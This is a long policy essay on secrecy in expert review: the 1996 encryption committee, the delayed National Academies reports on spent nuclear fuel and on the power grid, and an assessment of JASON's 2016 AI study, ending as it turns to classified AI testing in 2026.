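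The three uncleared members provided a further check. They endorsed the same findings and recommendations as the rest of the committee without having heard the secrets, which suggests that the unclassified argument was strong enough to persuade a careful reader. Their agreement does not prove that the secrets were unimportant, because their colleagues had told them so and they may have trusted that judgment.

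Some officials were unhappy with the conclusion. They conceded the briefings had been thorough, but argued that a person has to live with intelligence every day to understand its value. According to *Slouching towards crypto*, the president and vice president received thick books of intelligence each morning, based partly on intercepted messages and phone calls, and officials knew that universal encryption would remove large parts of those books.

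These officials had a point, since a few briefings may not convey how much a government relies on intercepted messages. But they did not identify any fact that the committee had missed. The committee had acknowledged that encryption would make intelligence and police work harder, but it thought that encryption would spread anyway and that the benefits, including protection against spies and thieves, outweighed the drawbacks. The officials and the committee mainly disagreed about how much the lost intelligence mattered, and access to secrets could not settle that by itself.

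### What the committee recommended and what the government did

The committee wanted the government to encourage wider use of encryption and to support ciphers and products that were open to public scrutiny, which SKIPJACK at the time was not. It said that Congress should not ban any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government and Congress should make encryption policy through open public discussion. The committee could not find a clear written statement of existing policy beyond very general remarks.

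It recommended relaxing export controls gradually but not abolishing them. Companies should easily be able to sell products with 56-bit DES abroad if they gave the government the technical specifications. They should also be able to sell stronger products to approved foreign companies that agreed to provide decrypted information when legally required. The committee thought keeping some controls would give the security agencies time to adjust.

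The committee was more critical of key escrow. Nobody had operated such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems facing the police, and promoting it aggressively might harm the market for new services. The committee advised the government to try key escrow for its own communications first. It also wanted more research into new technical methods for the police and intelligence agencies, and suggested that Congress consider making it a crime to use encryption with the intent to commit another federal crime.

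The recommendation against a domestic ban mostly supported what the administration was already saying. In August 1993 an EFF newsletter had printed a statement that the administration would not propose new laws to limit the use of encryption. FBI director Louis Freeh still called for a ban on strong encryption without escrow if his agents could not read what they intercepted, but by the late 1990s White House officials were ignoring him.

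The government was slower to accept the advice on exports and escrow. In 1996 it offered to let companies export DES-strength products if they promised to build key escrow into later ones, a plan critics called "Clipper III". The committee had advised allowing DES exports without this condition. That year a bill to relax the export rules stalled in Congress, partly because NSA briefings had persuaded some legislators that it would endanger national security. The committee had told the public that secret information was not essential to the debate, but the agencies still influenced Congress in private.

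By 1997 officials had stopped using the word "escrow" and spoke of "key recovery", under which users could choose private companies to hold their keys. SKIPJACK was then published, and the $210,000 machine broke a DES message. The machine made the committee's proposed export limit look too cautious only two years after the committee had described DES as strong enough for most commercial purposes. But the committee had also recommended relaxing the limits progressively, so a higher limit would have been consistent with its advice.

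Policy was moving toward what the committee had recommended, but it is hard to say how much the committee contributed. Levy describes its report as a call to arms and says that officials' objections made little impression on the public or on much of Congress. But he thinks the computer industry's lobbying probably did the most to change legislators' minds. Companies had good commercial reasons to fight the controls, and foreign governments were suspicious of any American escrow system. In May 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had argued that the export rules violated his right to publish encryption software. By then Levy thought the rules were unlikely to survive.

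The committee probably helped most by weakening the argument that critics would agree with the government if they knew the classified facts. Industry lobbyists could cite a report on which a former deputy director of the NSA and several former senior Justice Department and Pentagon officials had agreed with well-known critics of the government. Officials could still say that the committee had weighed the evidence badly, but they could no longer plausibly say that its members didn't know enough.

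### Why the 1996 report was more convincing

The two panels had different jobs. The 1993 reviewers had to judge whether a secret cipher was strong, which only people who had seen the design could do. This required specialists, and a committee of lawyers and former diplomats would have been little use. But however expert the reviewers were, the public could not check their verdict. For five years, people had to accept or reject it based on how much they trusted the five reviewers and the agency that had briefed them.

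The 1996 committee asked readers to take much less on trust. They could examine its arguments about trade, crime and privacy, and reject any recommendation that seemed poorly supported. The main claim they could not check was the cleared members' statement that the classified information made little difference. Their statement was easier to believe because the group included both sceptics and former officials with close ties to the agencies, and because the agencies did not want to hear it.

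The committee also had much more time than the SKIPJACK reviewers, who finished in about five weeks. It delivered its report 18 months after its first meeting and 13 months after the last member received a clearance, so some members must have waited about five months to take part fully. The full committee met for 23 days in all, held public sessions in San Francisco and Washington, and considered nearly 100 emails from the public. The SKIPJACK reviewers could not have consulted so widely in five weeks, but they could have asked for an independent check of the NSA's account before announcing that there was no significant risk.

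A few changes could have made the SKIPJACK review more persuasive without revealing the cipher. NIST could have asked the reviewers to examine the whole system, or at least the LEAF, before giving a verdict that the government would use to defend Clipper. It could have excluded people whose employers were building Clipper products. Uncleared experts could have questioned the reviewers in public about the tests, much as uncleared members of a mixed AI panel might question the unclassified part of an evaluation.

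The 1996 approach worked so well partly because the secrets turned out not to matter much. If the briefings had contained a decisive reason to control encryption, the cleared members could have told the public only that such a reason existed. The three uncleared members would then have had to trust their colleagues or dissent, and the public would again have been asked to trust a secret judgement.

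## National Academies studies that secrecy delayed or restricted

The 1996 encryption committee wrote a single public report because its cleared members had found that the classified information made little difference to the argument. Two later National Academies committees had less control over what they could publish. One studied whether terrorists could attack the used fuel at nuclear power plants, and the other studied attacks on the power grid. In both cases, a sponsoring agency checked the report for sensitive information before the Academies could release it, which delayed the public report on nuclear fuel by almost five months and the grid report by almost five years.

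### How the Academies run a study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) describes four stages in an Academies study. The Academies define the study, then select and approve a committee. The committee meets, gathers information and writes a draft, which other experts review. The Academies continue to watch for conflicts of interest after they approve the committee.

Many of the rules date from 1997. That year, a federal appeals court decision prompted Academies officials to seek relief from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), according to *Federal Research*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Congress excluded the Academies' committees from the Act's definition of an advisory committee and gave them their own section 15, which is now section 1014 of title 5 of the U.S. Code.

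Section 15 requires the Academies to publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint, and to let the public comment before the appointments or, if that is not practicable, immediately afterwards. The Academies make these appointments provisional and allow 20 days for comments, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. They open another comment period whenever they add a member.

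Section 15 requires the Academies to announce meetings that will be open to the public, but not closed ones. When a committee gathers data from outsiders, the meeting must be open unless it would disclose matters that the Freedom of Information Act protects, such as classified information. For other meetings, the Academies need only publish a brief summary of who was present, what they discussed and what documents they received, and can withhold the summary if it would reveal protected matters. A committee on a secret subject can therefore do most of its work in private, but the public will know who its members are, which it usually doesn't for JASON.

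Breaking these rules, like federal control of a committee, bars agencies from using the committee's advice. The penalty is serious for an agency that wants the advice, but it gives the Academies no power over one that would rather not see the report published.

Members must tell the National Academies about relevant conflicts of interest, and the Academies must make their "best efforts" to appoint nobody who has one. The Academies may make an exception if the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly. Under their policy, a conflict is unavoidable when they cannot identify anyone else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict. This exception probably matters more in classified studies, because members must also be able to get a clearance.

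Critics say the Academies apply the conflict rules too loosely. POGO (2021) found that two of the 14 members of a committee on alleged overcharging by drug makers had disclosed conflicts, and seven more had undisclosed ties. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, reported "serious breaches" of the rules on conflicts and balance. It counted any relevant financial tie from the previous five years, a strict test that would exclude many people with recent experience in industry.

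Outside experts review a draft of every Academies report. They comment in confidence, do not have to endorse the conclusions and do not see the final draft. The Academies appoint two more people to check that the committee has carefully considered all the comments, and the published report names the reviewers. At least two reviewers of the nuclear fuel study told a reporter that they could not discuss the contents of the classified report, which shows that they knew them. A classified Academies report can therefore get criticism from outside the committee, whereas JASON relies largely on arguments among its own members.

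Section 15 lets the Academies decide whether a report would disclose protected matters, but they cannot overrule the government on what is classified. The section also sets no deadline for an agency's security review and gives the Academies no way to appeal the result.

### Attacks on spent nuclear fuel

Used fuel from a nuclear reactor gives off so much heat that it has to stay in a pool of water for about five years. Operators can then move it to a dry cask, a sealed, air-cooled container of steel and concrete. In 2005 the pools held most of the radioactive material that American reactors had ever produced, according to the New York Times article *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* (Wald, 2005). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Princeton professor Frank von Hippel and others published a paper arguing that an enemy could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly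 worse than Chernobyl". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintained that pools and casks were equally safe.

Congress told the Commission to arrange an Academies study of the question, with a classified report due within six months and an unclassified summary for the public within 12. The Commission and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsored the work. The Academies committee was going to judge the Commission's security analyses, but it needed the Commission to supply much of the evidence. The Commission also later decided what the public could read.

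The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the public version of the committee's report, lists 15 members. The chairman was Louis Lanzerotti, a geophysicist. The members included a retired Commission official, a retired employee of GE Nuclear Energy, and Peter Zimmerman, who had once commissioned JASON's review of the hafnium bomb. Others were experts in heat transfer, ballistics, structural engineering and terrorism, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

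The committee met six times between February and June 2004. Most of its information-gathering sessions were closed because they dealt with classified material, but it held open sessions at three meetings to hear from industry, independent analysts and the public. Some members also visited four American power plants and two storage sites in Germany, where the nuclear industry had already changed its storage designs to make them less vulnerable.

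The committee had six months, so it could do little analysis of its own. It mainly checked whether existing studies by the Commission, DHS, industry and independent experts were objective, complete and credible. It did not study in depth how guards would respond to an attack, how radioactive material would spread or what protective measures would cost. According to the National Research Council, most of the Commission's studies were unfinished, so the members had to rely on presentations and discussions with technical experts.

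The main danger was a fire. Fuel rods have an outer tube of zirconium, called cladding. If an attack drained some or all of the water from a pool, the fuel could heat up until the cladding caught fire, and the fire could spread to other fuel. The committee concluded that a successful attack would be difficult but possible, and that a spreading fire could release large amounts of radioactive material. It did not know how many pools were at risk, because designs varied so much, and it asked the Commission to analyse each plant separately.

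The committee also suggested two fairly simple precautions. Operators could rearrange the fuel to keep the hottest pieces apart, which the members thought every plant could probably do quickly and cheaply. Operators could also provide water sprays that would work even after an attack badly damaged the pool or its building. Dry casks had inherent security advantages, since they need no pumps and divide the fuel among many strong containers, but they were suitable only for older fuel. The members thought terrorists would have difficulty stealing enough fuel for a significant "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material.

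Congress had not asked whether operators should move fuel into casks sooner, and the committee did not recommend doing so. It said more engineering and cost-benefit studies should come first (National Research Council).

### What the Commission disputed

On 15 July 2004, the committee briefed the agencies and Congress on its classified report. The Commission replied in September, and in March 2005 it sent Congress a detailed public response, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005). The Commission agreed with more of the report than one might expect from the later quarrel.

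| The committee's view | The Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| Analysts should consider the worst attacks that are physically realistic. | This would include unrealistic attacks and could mislead people about the actual risk. |
| The Commission should do more analysis of attacks with large aircraft or explosives, covering the full range of pool designs. | Some more analysis was worthwhile, but the committee wanted more than the Commission needed to make good decisions. |
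| Plants should take prompt steps against fires while this work continued. | Agreed. The Commission had issued orders in 2002 and 2003 and more advice in July 2004. |
| The Commission should review protection against insiders stealing loose fuel rods. | Such a theft was not credible, because the radiation would disable the thief and set off detectors. |
| An independent organisation should assess security measures. | Independent assessment was desirable, but the Commission's inspector general, two advisory committees and Congress's auditors already provided it. |
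| The Commission should share more information with plant operators and cask makers. | Agreed, within the limits of the rules on classified information. |

The most important disagreement was about which attacks to study. The committee used "maximum credible scenarios", meaning the attacks of each kind that would do the most damage if they succeeded. It excluded physically impossible attacks, such as flying a large aircraft into a pool below ground. The Commission used "reference scenarios", which it based on previous attacks or on its judgement of what terrorists might try.

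Both sides agreed that nobody could meaningfully calculate the probability of an attack. The Commission therefore had no measured probability to support its complaint that some of the committee's scenarios were "unreasonable", which makes the complaint hard to accept. But a regulator needs some way to limit what it requires of plants, and the committee's method does not show which of the worst cases are worth the cost of preventing. More classified information might have helped to describe what terrorists could do, but the government would still have had to decide how cautious to be.

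The committee criticised the Commission's heat calculations as simplistic and overly conservative, which in safety engineering usually means that they overstate the danger. The Commission said that more detailed calculations had since confirmed its original work, and it was running experiments to check the models further.

The Commission's answer on theft was also less reassuring than it sounded. The Commission acknowledged that plants had recently reported pieces of spent fuel missing from their pools, but said that the losses had occurred years earlier, under an older accounting system, and that there was no reason to suspect a dirty bomb. That is probably right, but plants had still lost track of highly radioactive material, so the committee's request for a review of loose rods was reasonable.

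### What the committee could not see

Even the committee found it "difficult and in some cases impossible" to get information it needed, according to the National Research Council. It particularly wanted details of the design basis threat, the Commission's description of the kind of attack that plants must be able to defend against. It also asked how the Commission measured the results of security inspections.

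The committee discussed these requests with the Commission on 24 January 2005. The Commission then accepted that the members needed more information and supplied some on 18 February, seven months after the committee finished its classified report. The members' clearances had not been enough to get them this information earlier, because the agency they were reviewing decided what they needed to know. The committee still thought it had enough evidence for sound findings, and it said most organisations responded well to its requests.

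People at the plants had even more trouble getting information. Much of the Commission's older security information was Safeguards Information, which is sensitive but unclassified material that the Commission can share on its own authority. After 2001 more of this information was classified, so the Commission had to follow the government's general rules on access. It arranged clearances for three to five people at each plant, but the documents had to stay in the offices of the Commission's resident inspectors. Companies that made dry casks received analyses of their own designs with the classified details removed.

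The committee thought these restrictions were slowing work on the vulnerabilities, because operators could not easily support or carry out measures when they could not read the reasons for them. It also argued that criticism from outside the Commission could improve its analyses. The Commission agreed that sharing mattered and said it had moved quickly wherever it had the authority.

### The public version

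The Academies sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a draft of the public report on 12 November 2004, according to the Commission's *NAS Document* (2004). The two sides had been discussing the summary since August. The Commission said the drafts it had received were "inappropriate for public release" and that presidential directives required it to protect information about critical infrastructure.

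A Commission official told Wald that the problem was "aggregation". The draft contained no secret facts, but readers could combine what it disclosed into something useful for an attack. This is a serious argument, since a group of experts can identify weaknesses that an attacker would not find by reading the same documents separately. But it also gives an agency a great deal of discretion, because any good study brings scattered facts together, and outsiders cannot check whether a particular combination is dangerous without seeing it.

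In March 2005 the Academies took the unusual step of sending members of Congress their version of the report, with the classified information removed but some sensitive safety information still in it. A few days later, on 14 March, the Commission sent Congress a response criticizing the report. The public could read this response while the report itself was still withheld. The Commission also defended itself by claiming that the study reinforced earlier findings that storage was safe and secure.

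Nils Diaz, the Commission's chairman, wrote in the covering letter that the committee had found that moving fuel into casks earlier "would be prudent". He said the finding lacked a sound technical basis. But according to the letter's own enclosure, the committee had said only that the Commission "might" reach that conclusion about some plants after analysing them individually. William Colglazier, the Academies' executive officer, called the Commission's account incomplete and "less than accurate". Von Hippel, one of the reviewers, thought the committee had not gone nearly far enough in urging dry storage and found the Commission's description "peculiar".

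Members of Congress also wanted the report published. David Price wrote to the Commission on 17 February to ask about progress, and Nita Lowey wrote on 29 March to ask it to resolve its objections quickly. The same day, the Commission gave the Academies the results of another review. Staff from both sides met on 30 March, the day Wald's article appeared, and reached an agreement, according to Diaz (2005). The timing suggests that pressure helped, though the Commission had ordered the extra review before the article came out.

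The Academies published the public version on 6 April, almost nine months after the classified version and probably about three months after Congress's deadline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC-NAS Reach Agreement on Spent Fuel Public Report* (2005) described the difficulty as balancing the public's right to know against the need to protect information from terrorists. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, was more critical, welcoming the end of the Commission's "unreasonable objections" in his office's *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel* (2005).

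The public version contained every finding and recommendation in the classified report, according to the National Research Council. The Academies had slightly reworded some of them and removed details that might help terrorists, but they considered the public version an accurate summary. In May, Diaz told Lowey that it contained the "vast majority" of the information in the version the Academies had submitted for review.

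If so, the Commission delayed a great deal of harmless material because of a small amount that it considered dangerous. It may have had good reasons to remove that small amount, but outsiders cannot judge them. Still, it could have identified the passages sooner, and Diaz more or less conceded this when he expressed regret at the delay and promised faster reviews. The Commission also set up an internal task force to review how it categorised information.

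It is harder to tell how much the study improved security. The Commission advised plants on further protection for their pools in July 2004, the month it received the classified report, and said that its measures were independent of the study. By February 2005 it was giving plants more specific recommendations, with any additional measures due by the end of August. Officials had the committee's advice throughout the dispute, so the delay may not have slowed these measures much. The delay mainly kept the public and independent analysts from judging the measures. A later National Academies committee re-examined both versions of the study.

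### The power grid

The second study began in the autumn of 2004, while the Academies were still arguing with the Commission. DHS had asked how to make the electricity grid less vulnerable to terrorists, how to restore power after an attack, and how to keep essential services going in the meantime. The committee had 18 members from universities, industry, state governments and other organisations, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University chaired it.

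Several committee members worked for power companies, and two worked for the Edison Electric Institute, the companies' trade association. They knew how the grid operated, but their employers had an interest in who would pay to protect it. Six members also briefed the committee. Tom Bowe of the grid operator PJM, an outside expert, briefed the committee and later reviewed its draft. The Academies often had to rely on the same small industry for members, evidence and criticism, though this does not mean that the conclusions were biased.

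This committee gathered its information from public sources, unlike the nuclear committee. Its members wanted officials and companies to understand the problem well enough to act, but they did not want to give terrorists a "cookbook", so they were deliberately vague about some vulnerabilities and methods of attack.

The National Research Council concluded that a small number of well-informed attackers could severely damage the system that carries electricity from power stations to customers. It noted that transmission lines can run for hundreds of miles and that many important facilities had no guards. Individual companies had built the grid to serve their own customers, but competitive markets now used it to move power between regions, which most of it was not originally designed to do.

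The committee finished its report in the autumn of 2007, and the Academies hoped to publish it by the end of the year. Their contract required them to submit it to DHS for a security review first. In August 2008, after long discussions, DHS classified the whole report on the authority of its under secretary for science and technology.

The Academies believed that the report contained no restricted information, and they asked for the formal guidance behind DHS's decision. DHS did not provide it. DHS may have shared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's worry about aggregation. But because DHS did not explain its argument or identify the dangerous passages, the Academies could hardly respond or revise the report.

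In August 2010 the Academies formally requested a new review. DHS finished it in August 2012 and cleared everything for release except several pages, which people with the necessary clearance can still read. The public text was nearly the same as the one DHS had classified in full four years earlier. DHS could probably have removed those pages in 2008 and published the rest. The other possibility, that the danger had fallen sharply by 2012, is less likely because the Academies' presidents still considered the main findings highly relevant.

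The secrecy probably did more practical harm than in the nuclear case. More than 90 per cent of the grid was privately owned and regulated by the states, so DHS could do little about most of the weaknesses by itself. DHS did use the report to focus research on a "recovery transformer" that engineers could install quickly if attackers destroyed many large transformers. But the power companies, states and cities that would have to make most of the improvements could not read the findings. The committee had also recommended that DHS develop guidelines to help cities, counties and states assess their vulnerability to long power cuts, according to the National Academies' *Electric Power Grid Inherently Vulnerable to Terrorist Attacks*.

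The report was also old by the time it came out. One committee member, Edward Badolato, had died in November 2008. The Academies planned a workshop on what had changed since 2007, and their presidents cited large blackouts in the south-western United States in 2011 and in India in 2012 as evidence that the advice was still needed.

### Why the grid report waited longer

Congress had ordered the nuclear study and specified that the public should get a version within a year. When the Commission objected, the Academies could appeal to members of Congress who were already expecting the report. DHS itself had requested the grid study. In their foreword to the grid report, the Academies' presidents describe their own requests to DHS but mention no help from Congress.

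The nuclear committee also expected to write two reports. Its members could put the sensitive details in the classified report and then argue with the Commission about how much to leave out of the public one. The grid committee wrote a single report that it thought was already safe to publish. The Academies' duty to publish an abbreviated version was of little use while DHS treated the whole report as secret and would not explain why.

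The Commission's objections were easier to resolve because it gave reasons, even if some were weak. Its staff could discuss particular passages with the Academies, and once both sides made a serious effort, they settled the matter in about two days. DHS gave the Academies nothing comparable to negotiate over. The Academies may also have been too patient, since they waited two years after the classification to formally request a new review.

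Agencies could avoid most of these delays and restrictions by agreeing to a deadline in the contract and promising to identify the passages they want removed. They would still make the final decision about what is classified, but they would have to apply it to particular sentences. The contract for the grid study gave DHS the right to review the report, and DHS took almost a year just to decide to classify it.

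## JASON's 2016 study of artificial intelligence

JASON's members studied artificial intelligence for the Pentagon in 2016. They used no classified material, so secrecy did not delay the study, and *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* came out in January 2017. Almost ten years later, readers can compare what the members said about a fast-moving field with what happened.

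### What the Pentagon asked

The sponsor, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, asked JASON to explain the technologies behind the recent advances in AI to technical readers who knew no computer science. The sponsor also asked how these advances might relate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any task a person can, and what special role the Pentagon might have in supporting basic research. The charge, as JASON summarised it, did not include the question of whether AI endangered humanity.

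JASON considered only unclassified basic research and heard nothing about weapons under development, so its members did not need their clearances. Most of the briefings came from academics, but the assistant secretary gave one on military strategy, and Peter Norvig of Google gave another that supplied several of the study's diagrams. The case therefore shows how a group of cleared scientists, most of them probably from fields other than AI, handled an unclassified subject, but not how they would have handled secret evidence about AI.

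The study does not name its authors, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them had worked on AI. JASON's 1995 study of nuclear testing, by contrast, was signed by people who had designed warheads.

### How neural networks work

Most of the recent advances came from deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant b:

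z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The neuron then usually passes on z if z is positive and zero otherwise. This last step lets a network learn complicated patterns. Without it, any number of layers would amount to one linear calculation, which can only separate things that a straight line or flat surface can divide.

To train a network to recognise animals, engineers give it labelled pictures, measure the errors in its answers, calculate how much each weight contributed to them, and adjust the weights slightly. They may repeat this over the whole set of pictures a thousand times or more. The basic ideas were in place by the 1980s, but using them to train large networks required large collections of labelled data and fast enough graphics processors (GPUs).

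JASON estimated that training a network could easily take 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. One GPU performing 10¹³ operations a second would need between 10⁵ and 10⁸ seconds, or about a day to three years. Designers therefore chose networks that they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. Doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the training time. Larger networks with more data were more accurate, so progress depended heavily on better hardware.

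The study also briefly described training a language model by feeding a network a sentence one word at a time and making it predict the next word. JASON presented this as a way to translate sentences or answer questions about them. Developers later trained general-purpose language models on the same task at a vastly larger scale.

### Why nobody could fully check them

JASON's main technical concern was what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. Engineers can check the code that runs a network much as they check other software. The millions or billions of weights that result from training are harder to check, because nobody can work out from them how the network will respond to every possible input. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights, and will probably give different answers in unusual cases.

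JASON illustrated the problem with a picture of a panda, which a network had identified correctly with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers calculated which small changes to the pixels would move the picture most directly towards the network's category for gibbons. They added this pattern, which looked like random noise, at a weight of 0.007. The result still looked like a panda to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, and JASON thought there would always be some combinations that a network got wrong. Such mistakes could be acceptable in some commercial products, but probably not in military systems.

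JASON compared AI with the early software industry, in which skilled people produced working products by trial and error before they had a science to guide them. It suggested using neural networks as components of larger systems, with other parts to supervise them.

This was probably the best part of the study. It also implies that anyone reviewing AI would have to run tests, because even a panel with complete access to a model's code and weights could not deduce how the model would behave.

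JASON made six recommendations to the Pentagon:

- Track and invest in the fastest-moving areas of AI, with the help of knowledgeable staff.
- Support the development of AI as an engineering discipline, with particular attention to the "ilities".
- Keep spending on AGI modest and give more support to AI that helps people do their work.
- Label the department's own large data sets for research, and save operational data.
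- Give researchers shared access to labelled data and GPUs.
- Look for uses of AI in small devices, and consider paying for special chips if the uses justify them.

A Pentagon spokesperson said the department read and carefully considered all of JASON's reports when making investment decisions, according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. This general assurance does not show that the department followed any of the six.

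### "At best uninformed"

JASON distinguished AI, which it described as a set of methods for particular tasks, from AGI, a small research area that sought general abilities. JASON used two tests for AGI. The first, taken from Wikipedia, was whether a machine could perform any intellectual task that a human can. The second was whether it could sustain long-term goals and intentions. These are different properties, because a machine could be good at almost everything without setting its own goals.

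JASON thought the Pentagon's use of the word "autonomous" added to the confusion. A robot sentry that follows complicated rules is autonomous only in the sense of being automatic, and JASON did not consider it even a small step towards a machine that chooses its own aims. Ilachinski (2020) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation CNA, that academics and the Pentagon still did not agree on what AI meant.

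JASON then discussed public warnings about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk had called AI the biggest existential threat. JASON said such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It saw a revolution under way in AI but no present signs of one in AGI.

For support, JASON quoted AI100, a Stanford-based project whose panel of prominent AI researchers had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". But Hawking was warning about a more advanced kind of AI than existed at the time, and the passage JASON quoted from him gave no date. A distant danger can still be real, so AI100's finding did not show that he was uninformed.

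The press overstated JASON's reassurance. Motherboard reported in its headline that the scientists had told the Pentagon AI would not threaten humanity, but JASON had not said this. Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) summarised the study as placing sentient machines far in the future and perhaps "permanently in the realm of fiction".

JASON was more careful in its technical chapters. One example was a photograph of a street musician with an accordion and a bag for tips. No system of the time could discuss whether a passer-by was likely to give him money, but JASON thought a network might plausibly learn to do so from a large enough record of human activity. It also saw no clear line between what computer vision could already do and what might require AGI. These passages anticipated the later course of AI better than the introduction did.

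### Which claims held up

| JASON's claim in January 2017 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neural networks are hard to explain and verify. | Held |
| Larger networks, more data and faster hardware improve results. | Held |
| The new methods might affect AGI "only modestly". | Failed |
| Policy limits self-driving vehicles more than technology does. | Failed |
| Deep learning will become one component of more complicated, hybrid systems. | Disputed |
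| The existential threats that people attribute to AI are not a serious concern. | Disputed |

Verification is still difficult. As late as June 2026, the White House was asking agencies to develop a way to measure models' cyber capabilities. Brundage and colleagues think outside auditors need to see a model's internals as well as its answers.

The study's most important failure was its forecast about AGI. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes dramatic advances in the breadth and depth of what AI can do. It identifies the transformer, a deep neural network design introduced in 2017, as a major breakthrough. OpenAI released GPT-1, a language model based on the transformer, in 2018.

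Researchers had not yet published the transformer design when JASON did its study, so JASON could hardly have assessed it. But the transformer is a type of deep neural network, so the advance came from the technology that JASON had expected to contribute little to AGI. A single language model can now translate, write programs and discuss a photograph, tasks that used to require separate systems. People still disagree about whether any model qualifies as AGI, but deep learning has clearly had more than a modest effect on the search for it.

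JASON's advice to spend little on AGI rested on the same forecast and looks just as wrong in hindsight. JASON's first recommendation was a partial safeguard, because a department with knowledgeable staff watching the fastest-moving areas would have had a good chance of noticing the change.

The study contradicted itself on self-driving vehicles. JASON said in the executive summary that deep learning had made them practical, but said in the chapter on military uses that, after millions of hours of tests, their performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments". It gave the example of a car that has to tell old lane markings from new ones after roadworks. JASON expected military ground vehicles to need at least another decade of hard work.

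JASON's prediction about deep learning is harder to judge. JASON expected researchers to become less dogmatic about training on enormous amounts of data with few built-in assumptions. That approach has since produced capable language models, but developers also connect them to search engines and other software, which fits JASON's prediction of hybrid systems.

Whether AI threatens human survival remains unsettled, but one of JASON's reasons for dismissing the idea has become weaker since 2017. Companies now run general-purpose models as agents that work towards an assigned goal over many steps. People disagree about whether this amounts to having long-term goals, but a system can do damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave it.

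### Consensus, expertise and the question

JASON's statement about "most computer scientists" was a numerical claim, but JASON cited no survey to support it. Researchers were already arguing about how to interpret the numbers. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, disputed an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In his response that November, Etzioni said that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data and that his article had provided some.

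Even if a survey had shown that most researchers expected advanced AI to be far off, it would not have shown that they considered the warnings uninformed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took the danger seriously, and JASON itself had praised his work on detecting secret nuclear tests, which it said could reduce the number of missed explosions by about 60 per cent.

Still, JASON's judgement probably reflected the prevailing view among experts more than anything else. AI100's panel of AI researchers reached a similar conclusion, so replacing JASON's physicists with computer scientists might have changed little. Even Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such dangers, agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term (Motherboard). He was more worried about an arms race in autonomous weapons.

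The members' fields may have mattered too. The study's account of deep learning drew heavily on two textbooks, as might be expected from people learning the subject for the occasion. Specialists might have been more careful to keep AI100's word "imminent". But the chapter on hardware is detailed and confident, and it is hard to say what expertise was missing without knowing who wrote the study.

The Pentagon also framed its question in a way that encouraged a summary of current opinion. It asked what the recent advances in AI were and how they related to AGI, and JASON answered largely with what academics had told it. If the Pentagon had asked which developments would show that AGI was getting closer, JASON's members would have had to consider how the consensus might be wrong.

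JASON called the successes of neural networks "unforeseen" and noted that the field had long been a backwater. It warned that other neglected areas, such as rule-based systems, might also revive. The same caution applied to AGI, but JASON saw little reason to treat the latest successes as steps towards it, because computers had won at chess and Go without any breakthrough in general intelligence.

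### Health and nuclear weapons

JASON finished a second AI study in December 2017. According to Health Information & the Law's *New JASON report* (2018), the Department of Health and Human Services commissioned the study through two of its agencies, with support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. The department asked how AI would affect public health and medical care, and JASON considered only applications that might be possible within ten years.

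In its later study of AI in health care, JASON thought some of the excitement might be justified. Early demonstrations had shown neural networks doing as well as the best clinicians on well-defined diagnostic tasks, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*. Aftergood's *JASON: Artificial Intelligence for Health Care* (2018) reports JASON's finding that AI was beginning to play a growing role in transforming health care. A claim about a particular diagnosis is much easier to check than a forecast about AGI, because researchers can test it against patients' records.

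JASON also raised the problem of reliability in its health study, warning that a lack of training data could hold the technology back and that misinformation could hamper its use, according to ExecutiveBiz. It recommended better ways to collect and share health data, and open policies that would let others reproduce the results of large computer models. Healthcare Innovation's *JASON Report* said the group would go on to consider where AI could help patients soonest and what data it would need.

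Among the public JASON reports from 2017 to January 2022 that the Federation of American Scientists lists, only these two have "artificial intelligence" in their titles. None of the listed reports is about the use of AI in nuclear weapons or their command, though JASON may have studied that subject in a classified report.

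## Who reviews frontier AI out of public view in 2026

JASON's 2016 study of AI did not require classified information. By August 2026, the US government had a classified standard for testing how well AI models can hack, and outside scientists would need security clearances to evaluate it. Staff at a small Commerce Department testing centre and private evaluators given access by AI companies also see information that the public cannot. None of these reviewers can order a company to hold back a model, though the government has suspended a model by other means.

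### The classified testing programme

President Trump called off the first signing of his order on AI security because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

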